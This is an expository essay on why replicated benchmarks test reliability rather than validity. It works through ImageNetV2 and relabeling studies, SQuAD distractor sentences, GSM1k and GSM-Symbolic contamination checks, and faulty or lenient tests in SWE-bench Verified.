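If a benchmark has a reliability of 0.99, its scores could correlate as highly as 0.995 with the ability it claims to measure, but the correlation could also be zero or negative. High reliability rules out only one serious objection, that scores change too much from sample to sample to track anything closely.

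Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, found that a language model's ratings were almost perfectly consistent across runs but had almost no agreement with survey answers on the same topics. The model rated how concerned each of 348 submissions to a European Commission consultation on regulating AI was about safety, rights and explainability. Five separate runs had an intraclass correlation of at least 0.994, where 1 is complete agreement. The ratings' correlations with the same respondents' survey answers were 0.029 on safety, 0.097 on explainability and 0.176 on rights.

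Random error in the ratings cannot explain such low correlations, because it would only have limited them to about 0.997. Random error in the survey cannot explain them either. By Spearman's formula, even the correlation of 0.176 would require a survey question with a reliability of about 0.03, which is practically noise. The ratings and the survey must largely have measured different things. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina suggest that organizations present their concerns differently in public statements, so the ratings may still be a good measure of what the organizations chose to emphasize. But it would be a mistake to use them to measure the attitudes reported in the survey, and a sixth run of the model would not have revealed that mistake.

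The psychologists Campbell and Fiske (1959) put reliability and validity on a single scale in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. Reliability is the agreement between two attempts to measure a trait by "maximally similar methods", and validity is the agreement between attempts that use "maximally different methods". Two random halves of one test set, like those on Kaggle, are about as similar as methods can be. ImageNetV2 is slightly closer to the validity end because it has later photographs and different annotators. The effort to keep those differences small made it better evidence about overfitting but moved it further from being a test of validity.

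### When the argument does not apply

Suppose a claim is only about D. For example, a parcel company wants to know how often its software misreads the address labels on one conveyor belt, and tests it on a random sample of those labels. T and D are then the same, so a second random sample is the right check. For this reason, Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström (2024), in *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems*, recommend test data that resemble the data a system will meet in use as closely as possible. In the fixed-layout world, model B is the best of the three, and there is nothing wrong with its use of location, because whether a rule is a shortcut depends on what people want to claim.

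A claim often covers D and some cases outside it. Suppose 80 percent of the cases in a task come from D and nobody knows anything about the rest. If a model's true error on D is 10 percent, its error on the task is between 8 percent, if it gets all the other cases right, and 28 percent, if it gets them all wrong. Economists call this *set identification*, because the data narrow the answer to a range. A replication would make the 10 percent figure more precise, but the range would stay 20 points wide, because its width comes entirely from the cases the benchmark leaves out.

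Assumptions from outside the data can also make a problem detectable. The two-worlds argument allows T to be anything. Assuming that location is irrelevant to the task rules out the fixed-layout world, and samples of D can then reveal a good deal. In the invented example, about 500 of the 10,000 pictures show an object in the "wrong" place for its label. Model A gets 90 percent of these right and model B gets none. Without the assumption, these are just the 5 percent of pictures that B gets wrong, but with it, they show that B doesn't use shape. The old test set also contains about 500 such pictures, so this check doesn't require a replication. In the original task, where location always matched the label, neither set would contain any.

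In medical speech datasets, researchers often record patients in one room and healthy volunteers in another, so a model can learn to diagnose people by the sound of the room. Test recordings from the same dataset won't reveal this. To detect it, Ferrer and colleagues suggest a partial-input baseline, in which a model is trained to predict the diagnosis from only the silent parts of the recordings. Those parts shouldn't contain any information about illness, so if the model does better than chance, the recording conditions must differ between patients and healthy volunteers.

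That conclusion depends on the assumption about silence, which comes from knowledge of speech and illness, not from the dataset. Even if the model does no better than chance on the silent parts, the room may still have left traces in the parts with speech, so the check can detect this problem but can't rule it out.

Knowledge about a model can also help rule out a shortcut. The network in the star-and-moon experiment by Geirhos and colleagues was fully connected, meaning that every unit in a layer receives input from every unit in the layer before. A convolutional network looks for the same patterns at every position in a picture, and they say this design would have prevented it from learning the location shortcut. Someone could therefore rule out reliance on location in such a network without any new pictures.

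### Replications that break an artifact by accident

An inexact replication can accidentally change an artifact. Suppose the people who rebuild the star-and-moon test are a little careless about layout, and location agrees with the label only 80 percent of the time in their version. Model B falls from 95 percent to 80, while A stays at 90. B fell because the shortcut is weaker in the new test set, but the replicators see only that one model lost 15 points, which could also come from overfitting or another small change in the pictures. To tell these explanations apart, they would have to suspect location and check it.

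The accident could instead have raised B's score to 98 percent, if location had agreed with the label 98 percent of the time in the new version. When a replica comes from a slightly different distribution D′, the two-worlds argument applies to D and D′ together. Two worlds can share both distributions and still differ in T, so the scores on both test sets would be the same in each world. Results on D′ are evidence about the task only for someone with reason to think that D′ resembles the task more closely than D does. Such accidents also become less likely as replicators get better at copying the original.

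### Gaps that count against the model

So far the benchmark has flattered the models, but the validity gap can also be negative. Suppose the person who labeled the stars and moons got 8 percent of them wrong, and that model A's mistakes have nothing to do with the labeler's. A picture counts as an error if the model is wrong and the label right, or the model right and the label wrong. With ε for the share of wrong labels, this gives

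L_D = L_T(1 − ε) + (1 − L_T)ε.

With ε = 0.08 and an observed error of 10 percent, L_T is about 2.4 percent. Model A would then be right about 97.6 percent of the time, and its score of 90 percent would understate its accuracy by more than 7 points. If the same person labeled a fresh sample in the same way, A would score 90 percent again.

Someone who knows what stars and moons look like could easily find the wrong labels by looking through the pictures. The scores alone cannot distinguish a model that misreads one picture in ten from a much better model scored against carelessly made labels. They can also rank models in the wrong order. With 8 percent of the labels wrong, a model that recognized every shape would score 92 percent. Model B, which uses only location, would beat it by 3 points on the old test set and by about the same margin on every large fresh sample.

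## What ImageNetV2 inherited from ImageNet

ImageNet's official labels are sometimes wrong, and more often they name only one of several objects in a picture. Most of these faults come from how ImageNet's makers collected and checked the photographs, a procedure that Recht and colleagues deliberately repeated for ImageNetV2.

### From a search query to a label

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) explain in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* that the search query used to find each ImageNet image fixed its label before annotators saw it. A picture found by searching for "whippet" could enter the benchmark only as a whippet. The workers on Mechanical Turk only confirmed or rejected that label, without knowing what the other 999 classes were.

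ImageNetV2 differs from ImageNet in its dates, workers and cutoffs, but it repeats each of the steps below.

| Step in ImageNet | What ImageNetV2 copied | Error the step can produce |
|---|---|---|
| Choose 1,000 classes from WordNet | The same 1,000 classes | Some classes overlap or mean the same thing ("laptop" and "notebook"), and 118 of them are dog breeds |
| Take the validation images almost entirely from Flickr | Flickr, with later uploads | Pictures that people post online may differ from what a model meets elsewhere |
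| Search for each class's WordNet synonyms, sometimes adding a broader term or a translation | The same kinds of queries | A wrong search result arrives with a wrong label attached |
| Show workers a grid of candidates and ask which ones contain the class | The same question, with 48 images per grid | Workers accept similar classes because they see no alternatives |
| Tell workers to ignore other objects and clutter | The same instruction | The label may name a minor object |
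| Keep one official label per image | The same rule | A model loses points for correctly naming something else in the picture |

The hand review at the end of the replication left these choices in place, because Recht and colleagues judged the new pictures against original ones from the same class. This kept the classes consistent with ImageNet, including those whose contents don't match their names. For example, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) reports that ImageNet's "tiger cat" class contains striped house cats, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers.

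Tsipras and colleagues measured how often workers accept labels other than the official one when asked ImageNet's yes-or-no question. They took 10,000 validation images, ten from each class, and collected other possible labels from the top five predictions of ten models. Then they asked workers the original question about each label. For nearly 40 percent of the images, workers accepted some other label at least as often as the official one. This is partly because many pictures contain several objects, but workers sometimes accepted as many as ten classes for a picture in which they saw only one object. They chose far fewer when they saw the plausible labels side by side. ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier, and someone asked about one breed at a time ("is this a Norfolk terrier?") will probably say yes to several.

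An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who selected it when given a class name and asked which images contained that class. The question is leading because it gives workers the label. Recht and colleagues matched ImageNetV2's selection frequencies to those of ImageNet's validation set, but that can't show whether workers would have picked the same labels from a list.

### Which object the label names

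In a second round, Tsipras and colleagues asked workers to mark every distinct object in each image and say which was the main one. Of the 10,000 images, 2,156 contained objects from at least two ImageNet classes. In 650 of those, most workers chose a main object other than the one in the official label.

All the models that Tsipras and colleagues tested were at least 10 points less accurate on pictures with several objects. This difference almost disappeared when the researchers counted the name of any object in the picture as correct. The official metric therefore understates how well the models recognize objects.

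The convention also lets models score points for something other than recognizing objects. On the 650 images where people preferred another main object, models gave the official label far more often than they would have by picking an object in the image at random. For example, one class is "pickelhaube", the spiked helmet of the old Prussian army. Pictures of the helmet usually show a soldier in uniform, and people tend to call the uniform the main object. But a search for "military uniform" seldom returns a pickelhaube, so a model trained on ImageNet can learn that the official label is the helmet when both are present.

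A model that answers "pickelhaube" has named something in the picture, but its tendency to name the helmet rather than the uniform reflects how ImageNet's makers searched for photographs. That tendency is just as useful on ImageNetV2, whose pictures came from the same kinds of searches.

### New labels for the old photographs

A replication changes the photographs and keeps the labeling convention. *Relabeling* does the opposite, so it can test whether scores depend on the convention. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, relabeled the whole validation set in four steps:

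1. They collected possible labels from 19 models. Five experts labeled 256 images, and the researchers used these to find six models whose suggestions together covered 97 percent of the correct labels.
2. Where all six models agreed with the official label, they kept it. That left 24,889 of the 50,000 images to check.
3. Five people judged each remaining image. They saw up to eight possible labels at once and answered yes, no or maybe for each.
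4. A statistical model combined the answers, giving less weight to less reliable raters. For animals, which are hard for non-experts, the official label counted as a sixth rater.

The result was 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. Beyer and colleagues dropped the other 3,163 images because they had no accepted label. Under their scoring rule, a model is right if its first guess is any of the accepted labels. By this rule, the official labels are right 90.0 percent of the time, slightly less often than the two best models in the study, which scored 90.5 percent.

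To find out whether models had learned the official convention, Beyer and colleagues compared them with an imaginary "unbiased oracle" that picks at random from all the accepted labels for a picture. If a picture shows a desktop computer, a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, the oracle will match the official label one time in four. On the "desktop computer" class, the oracle would match the official label 29.9 percent of the time, while Noisy Student, one of the best models of the time, matched it 71.1 percent of the time. On "cucumber", where a fifth of the pictures also show zucchini, the figures were 74.2 percent for the oracle and 93.2 percent for Noisy Student.

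This comparison alone doesn't prove that the models exploited anything improper. If the official label usually names the most prominent object, a model that always names the most prominent object will also beat the oracle. The 650 images of Tsipras and colleagues are better evidence, because naming the most prominent object in those images would have led the models away from the official label. The effect was also not new in 2020. VGG-16, a much older network, reached 60.0 percent on images of desktop computers.

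Beyer and colleagues also checked how much of the progress on the official labels carried over to the new ones. They ranked their models by official accuracy and fitted a separate line to each half. Each extra point of official accuracy came with 0.86 points under the new labels among the weaker models, but only 0.51 among the stronger ones. They concluded that some of the recent progress came from fitting the quirks of ImageNet's labeling.

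### Why progress carried over to ImageNetV2

On ImageNetV2, each point of accuracy gained on the original images came with about 1.1 points on the new ones. This is compatible with the seemingly opposite result from Beyer and colleagues, because ImageNetV2 uses new images with the old labeling convention, while they used the old images with a new convention. A model that gets better at guessing which object the official label names will improve on both sets of images, but not under the new labels.

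Suppose an older model correctly names an object in the picture 90 percent of the time, and in 80 percent of those cases the object is the one in the official label. Its official accuracy is 0.90 × 0.80, or 72 percent. For a newer model the two figures are 92 and 90 percent, so its official accuracy is 82.8 percent. That is a gain of almost 11 points, and a faithful replication would show about the same gain. Under labels that accept any object in the picture, the gain is 2 points.

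Several networks appear in both studies. The official scores for three of them, AlexNet, ResNet-152 and NASNet-A Large, differ by at most 0.2 points between the studies. The table shows how much accuracy rose from each of these three to the next.

| Change of network | Original pictures, official labels | ImageNetV2, official labels | Original pictures, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-152 | +21.8 | +23.0 | +21.9 |
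| ResNet-152 to NASNet-A Large | +4.2 | +5.2 | +2.8 |

The first improvement carried over fully to both tests. The second carried over to the new pictures but only partly to the new labels. The comparison covers only three networks, and the 5.2 could be off by about a point, but one would expect this pattern if models had begun to learn the convention.

One other possible cause of the slope of 0.51 is adaptive overfitting. Beyer and colleagues used photographs on which developers had compared their models for years, so the models could have been tuned to the official labels of those pictures. The ImageNetV2 results make serious overfitting unlikely for models up to 2018, but they are weaker evidence about later ones. The best model in the ImageNetV2 study had an official accuracy of 82.9 percent, and seven of the models that Beyer and colleagues tested were above that, up to 88.4 percent.

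The line also flattens because scores are higher under the new labels and have less room to rise. Applying the inverse of Φ to the published accuracies, as with Recht and colleagues' results, adjusts for the ceiling at 100 percent. The slope is then about 1.1 for the weaker 15 of the 29 individual models and 0.7 for the stronger 14, so the ceiling explains some of the flattening but not all of it. The highest achievable score may also be well below 100 percent, since the new labels contain mistakes too, and that would explain a little more.

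Like Beyer and colleagues, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) accepted every valid label in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. They found an almost perfectly linear relationship between official accuracy and the new accuracy. This seems to contradict Beyer and colleagues, but the 72 models dated from 2012 to 2018, so most came before the models that depart from a straight line in the other study.

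A more direct check is to relabel ImageNetV2 itself, as Anzaku, Hong and colleagues (2024) did in *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement*. A model suggested 20 labels per picture, two annotators reviewed each picture, and more experienced annotators took a second look at the 6,425 pictures that needed it. They then compared 57 strong models. Each extra point of ordinary accuracy came with only 0.58 points under the new labels, close to the 0.51 for strong models on the original pictures. The fit was looser, with ordinary accuracy accounting for 76 percent of the variation, and ceilings could have flattened this line as well. Still, a similar slope on a different set of photographs suggests that the cause is something the two benchmarks share, and the convention is the obvious candidate.

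### How many pictures have several right answers

Estimates of how many images have more than one valid label vary widely.

| Study | Original ImageNet | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Beyer and colleagues | 16% | – |
| Shankar and colleagues, first round | 18% | – |
| Tsipras and colleagues | 22% | – |
| Shankar and colleagues, 1,000 images from each set | 30.0% | 34.4% |
| Volkov and colleagues | 33% | – |
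| Anzaku, Hong and colleagues | – | 48% |

Much of this variation comes from how carefully the annotators looked and how many labels they could choose from. Only Shankar and colleagues had the same people label both sets in the same way, and they found nearly the same share in each. A faithful copy should produce this similarity, and because of it, comparing scores on the two sets could not have exposed the problem.

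Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, argue that images with several labels explain most of the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2. They ran 315 models on ImageNet and ImageNetV2. Accuracy fell by 6 to 14 points when they scored the models with the official labels, and by 0 to 11 points when they accepted several answers per image. For 78 models, the second drop was less than 1 point.

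However, their labels for the original images came from Beyer and colleagues, who found several answers for 16 percent of them, and their labels for ImageNetV2 came from the relabeling in which 48 percent of images had several answers. A guess is more likely to count as correct when an image has more accepted labels, so the ImageNetV2 labels raised the scores there and made the drop look smaller.

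The figures from Shankar and colleagues give a fairer estimate of how much multi-label pictures contributed to the drop. The share of these pictures was 4.4 percentage points higher in ImageNetV2, and models score about 10 points lower on them under the official labels, so the difference explains only about half a point of the drop. When Shankar and colleagues scored both sets by the more generous rule, accuracy still fell by 5 to 8 points, compared with 11 to 14 under the official labels.

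Even this reduction is weak evidence about the cause of the drop, because gaps shrink whenever scores rise toward 100 percent. Under the generous rule, ResNet-50, a smaller version of ResNet-152, scored 84.2 percent on the original set and 75.7 on the new one. Under the official labels it scored 76.1 percent on the original set, and Recht and colleagues' fitted line predicts about 64 on ImageNetV2. On the scale that allows for the ceiling, the drop is 0.31 with the new labels and 0.34 with the old. Shankar and colleagues also annotated pictures from all three versions of ImageNetV2, and Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues point out that it is unclear which version their 1,000 test pictures came from. If some came from the easier versions, that alone would make the drop smaller.

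### People on both test sets

Shankar and colleagues also tested five people, all co-authors of the study. The five trained on other ImageNet pictures and wrote a 400-page guide to the classes. Over about four weeks, they each labeled 1,000 pictures from each set, shuffled together, and they spent a median of 26 seconds on a picture.

Unlike the models, the human labelers did about equally well on both sets. Their accuracy ranged from 91.9 to 97.3 percent on ImageNet and from 91.1 to 96.7 percent on ImageNetV2. No labeler's two scores differed by more than one percentage point, whereas the best model fell from 95.5 to 89.6 percent.

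The conditions were not ideal. The five people also reviewed the answer key after the test, though they couldn't see which answers were their own, and three of them had labeled the same pictures several months earlier. But the other two had never seen the pictures, and their scores also stayed within a point. ImageNetV2's pictures are therefore probably no harder for a careful person, and the models' remaining drop reflects a real weakness that the replication helped expose.

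The comparison also showed that people and models find different things difficult, which a score on either set would not show. All five people got the same ten of the 2,000 pictures wrong, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 models got the same 27 wrong, and 19 of those showed inanimate objects. On the 590 object classes, the best people were right more than 99 percent of the time on both sets, while the best model scored 95 percent on ImageNet and 89 percent on ImageNetV2.

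Many of ImageNet's classes are dog breeds, so overall accuracy favors people and models that are good at telling dogs apart. Leaving out the dogs raised the ImageNet scores of the people tested by an average of 1.9 points and the best model's score by about half a point. ImageNetV2 has the same classes, so it gives dogs the same weight.

### Later corrections

The models in these 2020 studies are now old, but researchers have kept finding faults in the labels, including the corrected ones. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) examined the mistakes of models that were right more than 97 percent of the time on a set of pictures with several accepted labels. Nearly half of the supposed mistakes were valid answers that earlier annotators had missed, while about 40 percent were obviously wrong to human reviewers.

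Volkov and colleagues carried out the most thorough relabeling so far. Seven annotators they had trained went through all 50,000 validation images in groups of related classes, drew a box around each object, and rewrote class definitions that didn't fit the pictures. At first they tried to label every visible object, but the result depended on how far each person zoomed in, so they settled on the objects that a viewer notices right away.

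They found that about 12 percent of the official labels are wrong. This includes the 3.8 percent of pictures that contain nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. In other cases the label names a similar thing, such as a Saharan horned viper where the picture shows a sidewinder, a nearly identical snake from North America.

The corrections raised the scores of general-purpose models that handle both text and images by 5 to 6 points. GPT-5.4, for example, went from 72.5 to 77.6 percent. Models trained on ImageNet's own labels gained at most 1.2 points, and the best of them, EVA-02, stayed at about 91 percent. EVA-02 was far ahead of GPT-5.4 overall, but on pictures with a single valid label that differs from the official one, it was right 36 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for GPT-5.4.

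We would expect this if training on ImageNet teaches a model the benchmark's labeling conventions as well as how to recognize objects. The evidence is limited because the annotators could see suggestions from other models, including general-purpose ones late in the project, which may have biased them toward the answers such models give. But when the two kinds of model are compared using the official labels, part of the difference comes from which models have learned the conventions.

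Volkov and colleagues also estimated how many labels are wrong in ImageNetV2. They took the pictures on which GPT-5.4 and a second, quite different model gave the same answer. On the original ImageNet, this shared answer was wrong 4.74 percent of the time according to their new labels. On ImageNetV2, it disagreed with the official label 11.15 percent of the time. They attributed the difference to bad labels, which gives

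(0.1115 − 0.0474) × 6,801 ≈ 436

mislabeled pictures among the 6,801 on which the two models agreed. Volkov and colleagues call this a lower bound, but it could be too high. The calculation assumes that the two models make shared mistakes equally often on both sets, even though models generally do worse on ImageNetV2. It also compares the models with several accepted labels on one set and a single official label on the other. Some of the 436 pictures may therefore have a correct official label that is simply not the only correct answer. To find out how many, someone would have to relabel ImageNetV2 by the same rules that Volkov and colleagues used for the original.

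## Fresh questions in reading, arithmetic and coding

With ImageNet, researchers could change the photographs and keep the labeling convention, or do the reverse. Similarly, for each of three benchmarks of language and code, some researchers have gathered new questions of the same kind, and others have examined what the questions or the grading leave out.

### Reading: new questions about Wikipedia

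SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, tests reading comprehension with more than 100,000 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia. The answer is always a stretch of words in the paragraph, and the model has to pick it out. The usual metric, F1, gives partial credit for overlapping words. If P is the share of the model's words that belong to the reference answer, and R is the share of the reference answer's words that the model included, then

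F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If a model answers "Prague in 1880" when the reference answer is "Prague", its answer has a precision of 1/3 and a recall of 1, so it gets half credit. A model's score is its average over all questions, on a scale of 0 to 100.

By 2020, teams had been competing on SQuAD's hidden test set for almost four years. Miller, Krauth and colleagues built a new test set to find out whether this had inflated the scores (*The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, 2020). They drew 48 articles from the same list of 10,000 that SQuAD's makers had used, and took the text as it stood around June 2016, when SQuAD came out. Workers on Mechanical Turk then wrote questions and answers, using the original interface and instructions, for the original pay adjusted for inflation. This produced 7,938 questions.

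The researchers ran more than 100 models from the public leaderboard on the new questions. Scores differed from the originals by an average of 1.5 points, and the original scores accounted for 99 percent of the variation in the new ones. The fitted line had a slope of 0.92, slightly below 1, as one would expect from mild overfitting. But three of the researchers also answered about 1,000 questions from each set, and their average fell from 95.1 to 92.4, the same drop as for XLNet, the best model. People had not tuned themselves to the old test, so the drop probably comes from slightly less consistent reference answers in the new set.

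### Reading: distractor sentences

The new questions share a feature with the old ones that makes them easier than they look. A model can often find the answer by looking for the sentence that has the most words in common with the question, then picking a phrase of the right type, such as a name or a date. This works because an ordinary paragraph seldom contains two such sentences. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added a second one in four steps:

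1. They changed the meaning of the question by swapping some of its words. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" became a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
2. They chose a fake answer of the same grammatical type as the real one, in this case "Central Park".
3. They combined the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
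4. Crowd workers corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that contradicted the right answer.

The researchers put the new sentence at the end of the paragraph and asked the original question. In the harsher version, they tried up to five such sentences per question and counted the model's worst answer. The average F1 of sixteen models fell from 75.4 to 36.4, and 96.6 percent of the wrong answers from the four models they studied most closely came from the added sentence. In the milder version, they added one of the sentences at random, and people's scores fell only from 92.6 to 89.2.

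Those sixteen models are older than most of the best ones in the 2020 study, so comparing the two averages would be misleading. But Miller and colleagues also ran their own models on the distractors, which allows a comparison model by model. The table gives F1 scores.

| Model | Original test | New Wikipedia questions | One random distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet | 95.1 | 92.3 | 83.5 |
| BERT-Large | 92.7 | 90.8 | 71.1 |
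| BiDAF with self-attention and ELMo | 85.9 | 83.8 | 54.7 |
| Jenga | 82.8 | 80.1 | 52.1 |
| BiDAF (AllenNLP version) | 77.2 | 76.5 | 46.2 |

The last model lost less than a point on the new questions but 31 points when one irrelevant sentence followed the paragraph. The replication alone would have given no reason to doubt its score. The distractors also changed the ranking more than the new questions did. The Smarnet model scored 5.7 points below the BiDAF model with ELMo on the original test, but 5.4 points above it with distractors.

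SQuAD scores were still informative, because the models that did best on the original test were also the hardest to distract. XLNet lost only about 12 points. Progress on the benchmark therefore came with progress beyond word matching, but the scores overstated that progress.

Miller and colleagues found another limit when they repeated their procedure with different source texts. Compared with the original test, the models lost an average of 3.8 points on *New York Times* articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon product reviews, while people lost at most 3 points on any of them. XLNet stayed first on the new Wikipedia questions, but on the newspaper articles the share of its answers that exactly matched a reference answer fell from 89.9 to 50.9 percent, and its rank by that measure fell from 1st to 102nd.

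Developers can also train a model to pass a particular validity test. When Jia and Liang added distractors to BiDAF's training data, its score on the harsher test rose from 34.8 to 70.4. But when they moved the test's distractors to the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers, the retrained model scored 39.2, barely above the 34.3 of a model trained without distractors. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to avoid the usual fake answers.

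### Arithmetic: new problems in the old style

Language models learn from huge amounts of internet text, so their training data can include test questions, a problem called *contamination*. To check for contamination with GSM8K questions, Zhang, Da and colleagues commissioned GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems written entirely by people (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024).

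Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and had to write a new one that took a given number of steps to solve. Other people then solved the new problems without seeing the intended answers, and the researchers removed any problem for which a solver's answer differed from the intended one. This and a further quality check reduced 2,108 problems to 1,375. The researchers removed another 170 to match the sizes of the answers to those in GSM8K, because large numbers are harder for models.

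The new problems closely matched the old ones. People asked to pick the one new problem out of a group of five were right 21.8 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. In 15 minutes, they solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones, so the new set was no harder for them.

Unlike the replications of ImageNet and SQuAD, this one found clear overfitting. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, and nearly all the models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them. With test sets of this size, chance can easily produce a difference of about 3 points for a model that is right 80 percent of the time, but not an 8-point difference. The strongest models of the time, including those in the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, showed little or no drop.

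Memorization explains part of these drops. Models that assigned a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8K's test questions tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.36. But one of the most overfitted models, Math-Shepherd, assigned that text a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training passed on information about the solutions without including the questions. Developers may also have trained on similar problems or chosen between versions of a model by their GSM8K scores.

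Zhang and colleagues also concluded that even the overfitted models can reason. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems. This shows that it wasn't just reciting memorized answers, but it doesn't rule out a shortcut that works on every problem written in this style.

### Arithmetic: irrelevant details

GSM8K's problems generally contain only the information needed to solve them, so a model could take the shortcut of using every number in the question. New problems written in imitation of GSM8K will tend to allow the same shortcut. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a problem contains an irrelevant number.

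"GSM-Symbolic" turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with replaceable names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. A variant called GSM-NoOp adds a statement that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190. Both o1-mini, which OpenAI had trained specifically for reasoning, and the small open model Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

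All the models that Mirzadeh and colleagues tested did worse on these problems, and Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell by more than 65 percent. Most did no better when the researchers first showed them eight solved versions of the same problem without the irrelevant statement. But GPT-4o's accuracy hardly fell when only the names and numbers changed. The shortcut still works after a change of numbers, as it does on the new problems in GSM1k.

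The study's other results are harder to interpret. Of the 25 models, 21 were more accurate on the 100 original questions than on the average set of new versions, which Mirzadeh and colleagues take as a possible sign of contamination. But all the models answered the same 100 originals. If those questions had slightly easier numbers, most models would have done better on them, so the models' results are weaker evidence than independent results would be. The new versions also used a wider range of numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked that the models could still do the arithmetic, but they didn't match the sizes of the answers as closely as Zhang and colleagues had.

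They also found it telling that a model's accuracy varied between the 50 sets of new versions. The gap between the best and worst sets was more than 12 points for one model and about 15 for another. Each set has only 100 questions, however. If a model has an 85 percent chance of getting each question right, the standard deviation of its score is

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 100) ≈ 3.6 points.

The best and worst of 50 such scores typically differ by about 4.5 standard deviations, or 16 points. The variation still shows that a model could solve one version of a problem and fail another. Mirzadeh and colleagues say the scores of a student who understood the mathematics wouldn't vary this much, but they compared the models only with each other.

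Mirzadeh and colleagues also made the problems longer. In one, a 60-minute phone call costs $0.60 a minute, so the answer is $36. If the price drops to $0.50 after 10 minutes, the answer is $31. If it drops again to $0.30 after 25 minutes, the answer is $24, and a 25 percent discount on bills over $10 brings it down to $18. Accuracy fell faster with each added condition. A solver that made slips at a constant rate would lose the same proportion of its accuracy at each step, so slips alone wouldn't explain a drop that speeds up. But as Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge, one more condition can add more than one step.

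GSM-Symbolic suggests that the models of the time were "not capable of genuine logical reasoning", which goes further than its evidence. In the kiwi problem, the models misjudged which facts mattered but did the rest of the arithmetic correctly. This mistake counts heavily against their mathematical ability if that means solving everyday problems, where nobody removes the irrelevant details first, but much less if it means only calculating from a tidy description. Today's models are also far better at mathematics than those of 2024, so the experiment is better evidence about what GSM8K leaves out than about what language models can do now.

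### Coding: tests that fail correct solutions

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task comes from an *issue*, a bug report or request that someone posted on GitHub, a website where programmers share and discuss code. The model gets the issue and the project's code, and has to write a change that resolves the issue. Automated tests then check the result. These tests usually come from the *pull request*, the proposed change with which a human programmer resolved the issue. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

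OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having people remove unsuitable tasks from an earlier version, and stopped using it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* gives two reasons, the first of which is contamination. According to Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is ‘contaminated’ by broken tests* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reproduce the exact fixes for some tasks.

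The second reason is that many tests fail correct solutions. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its models often failed, 27.6 percent of the benchmark, and found faulty tests in at least 59.4 percent of those tasks. In 35.5 percent of the audited tasks, the tests required particular function names that the task description didn't mention. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that had nothing to do with the issue.

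The roughly 82 faulty tasks make up 16 percent of the benchmark. A model that solved every task but failed those 82 because of their tests would score about 84 percent. The best published score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in the previous six months, so progress may have slowed largely because there was little left to gain. The 84 percent estimate is rough, since a model can sometimes guess the required name and the other 362 tasks may also have faulty tests.

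The two faults also make each other worse. A model trained on the original fix may reproduce the function name that the tests require, while an equally skilled model that wasn't trained on it fails, so the score on such a task depends partly on memorization.

### Coding: newer issues and the same kind of test

Collecting new issues largely solves the first problem. SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench, both begun in 2025, regularly collect recent issues from GitHub, so they can test models on issues resolved after the models' training ended. Both still grade a solution with tests from the pull request that resolved the issue.

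OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* explains why such tests can be too strict. Programmers write them to check one change, often after a long discussion with the project's maintainers, who decide what goes into its code, so the tests may reject other correct solutions. This is as true of an issue from last month as of one from 2019. Refreshed benchmarks can be screened for bad tasks, but human reviewers had screened SWE-bench Verified too.

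OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, which draws on more varied projects and on code with restrictive licenses, to make contamination less likely. Models that had scored about 70 percent on SWE-bench Verified scored only about 23 percent on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks, according to Whale Alert. That drop doesn't measure contamination, because the tasks come from different projects and may be harder.

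### Coding: asking the maintainers

Tests can also be too lenient. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, studied whether maintainers would *merge* solutions that had passed the tests, meaning accept them into the project's code. The solutions were by AI agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 of them, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*.

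Maintainers would not have merged about half of the solutions that passed the tests. On average, their merge rate was 24 percentage points below the benchmark score, according to the summary of the study on daily.dev, a news site for programmers. Maintainers sometimes reject good work, so METR also had them review changes written by people and used those reviews to adjust the results.

According to The Decoder, many of the solutions that maintainers rejected had basic functional errors and didn't fix the underlying problem. These rejections count against even the narrower claim that the scores measure whether models fix bugs. Rejections for untidiness or a poor fit with the project's style would not, because code with those faults can still fix the bug.

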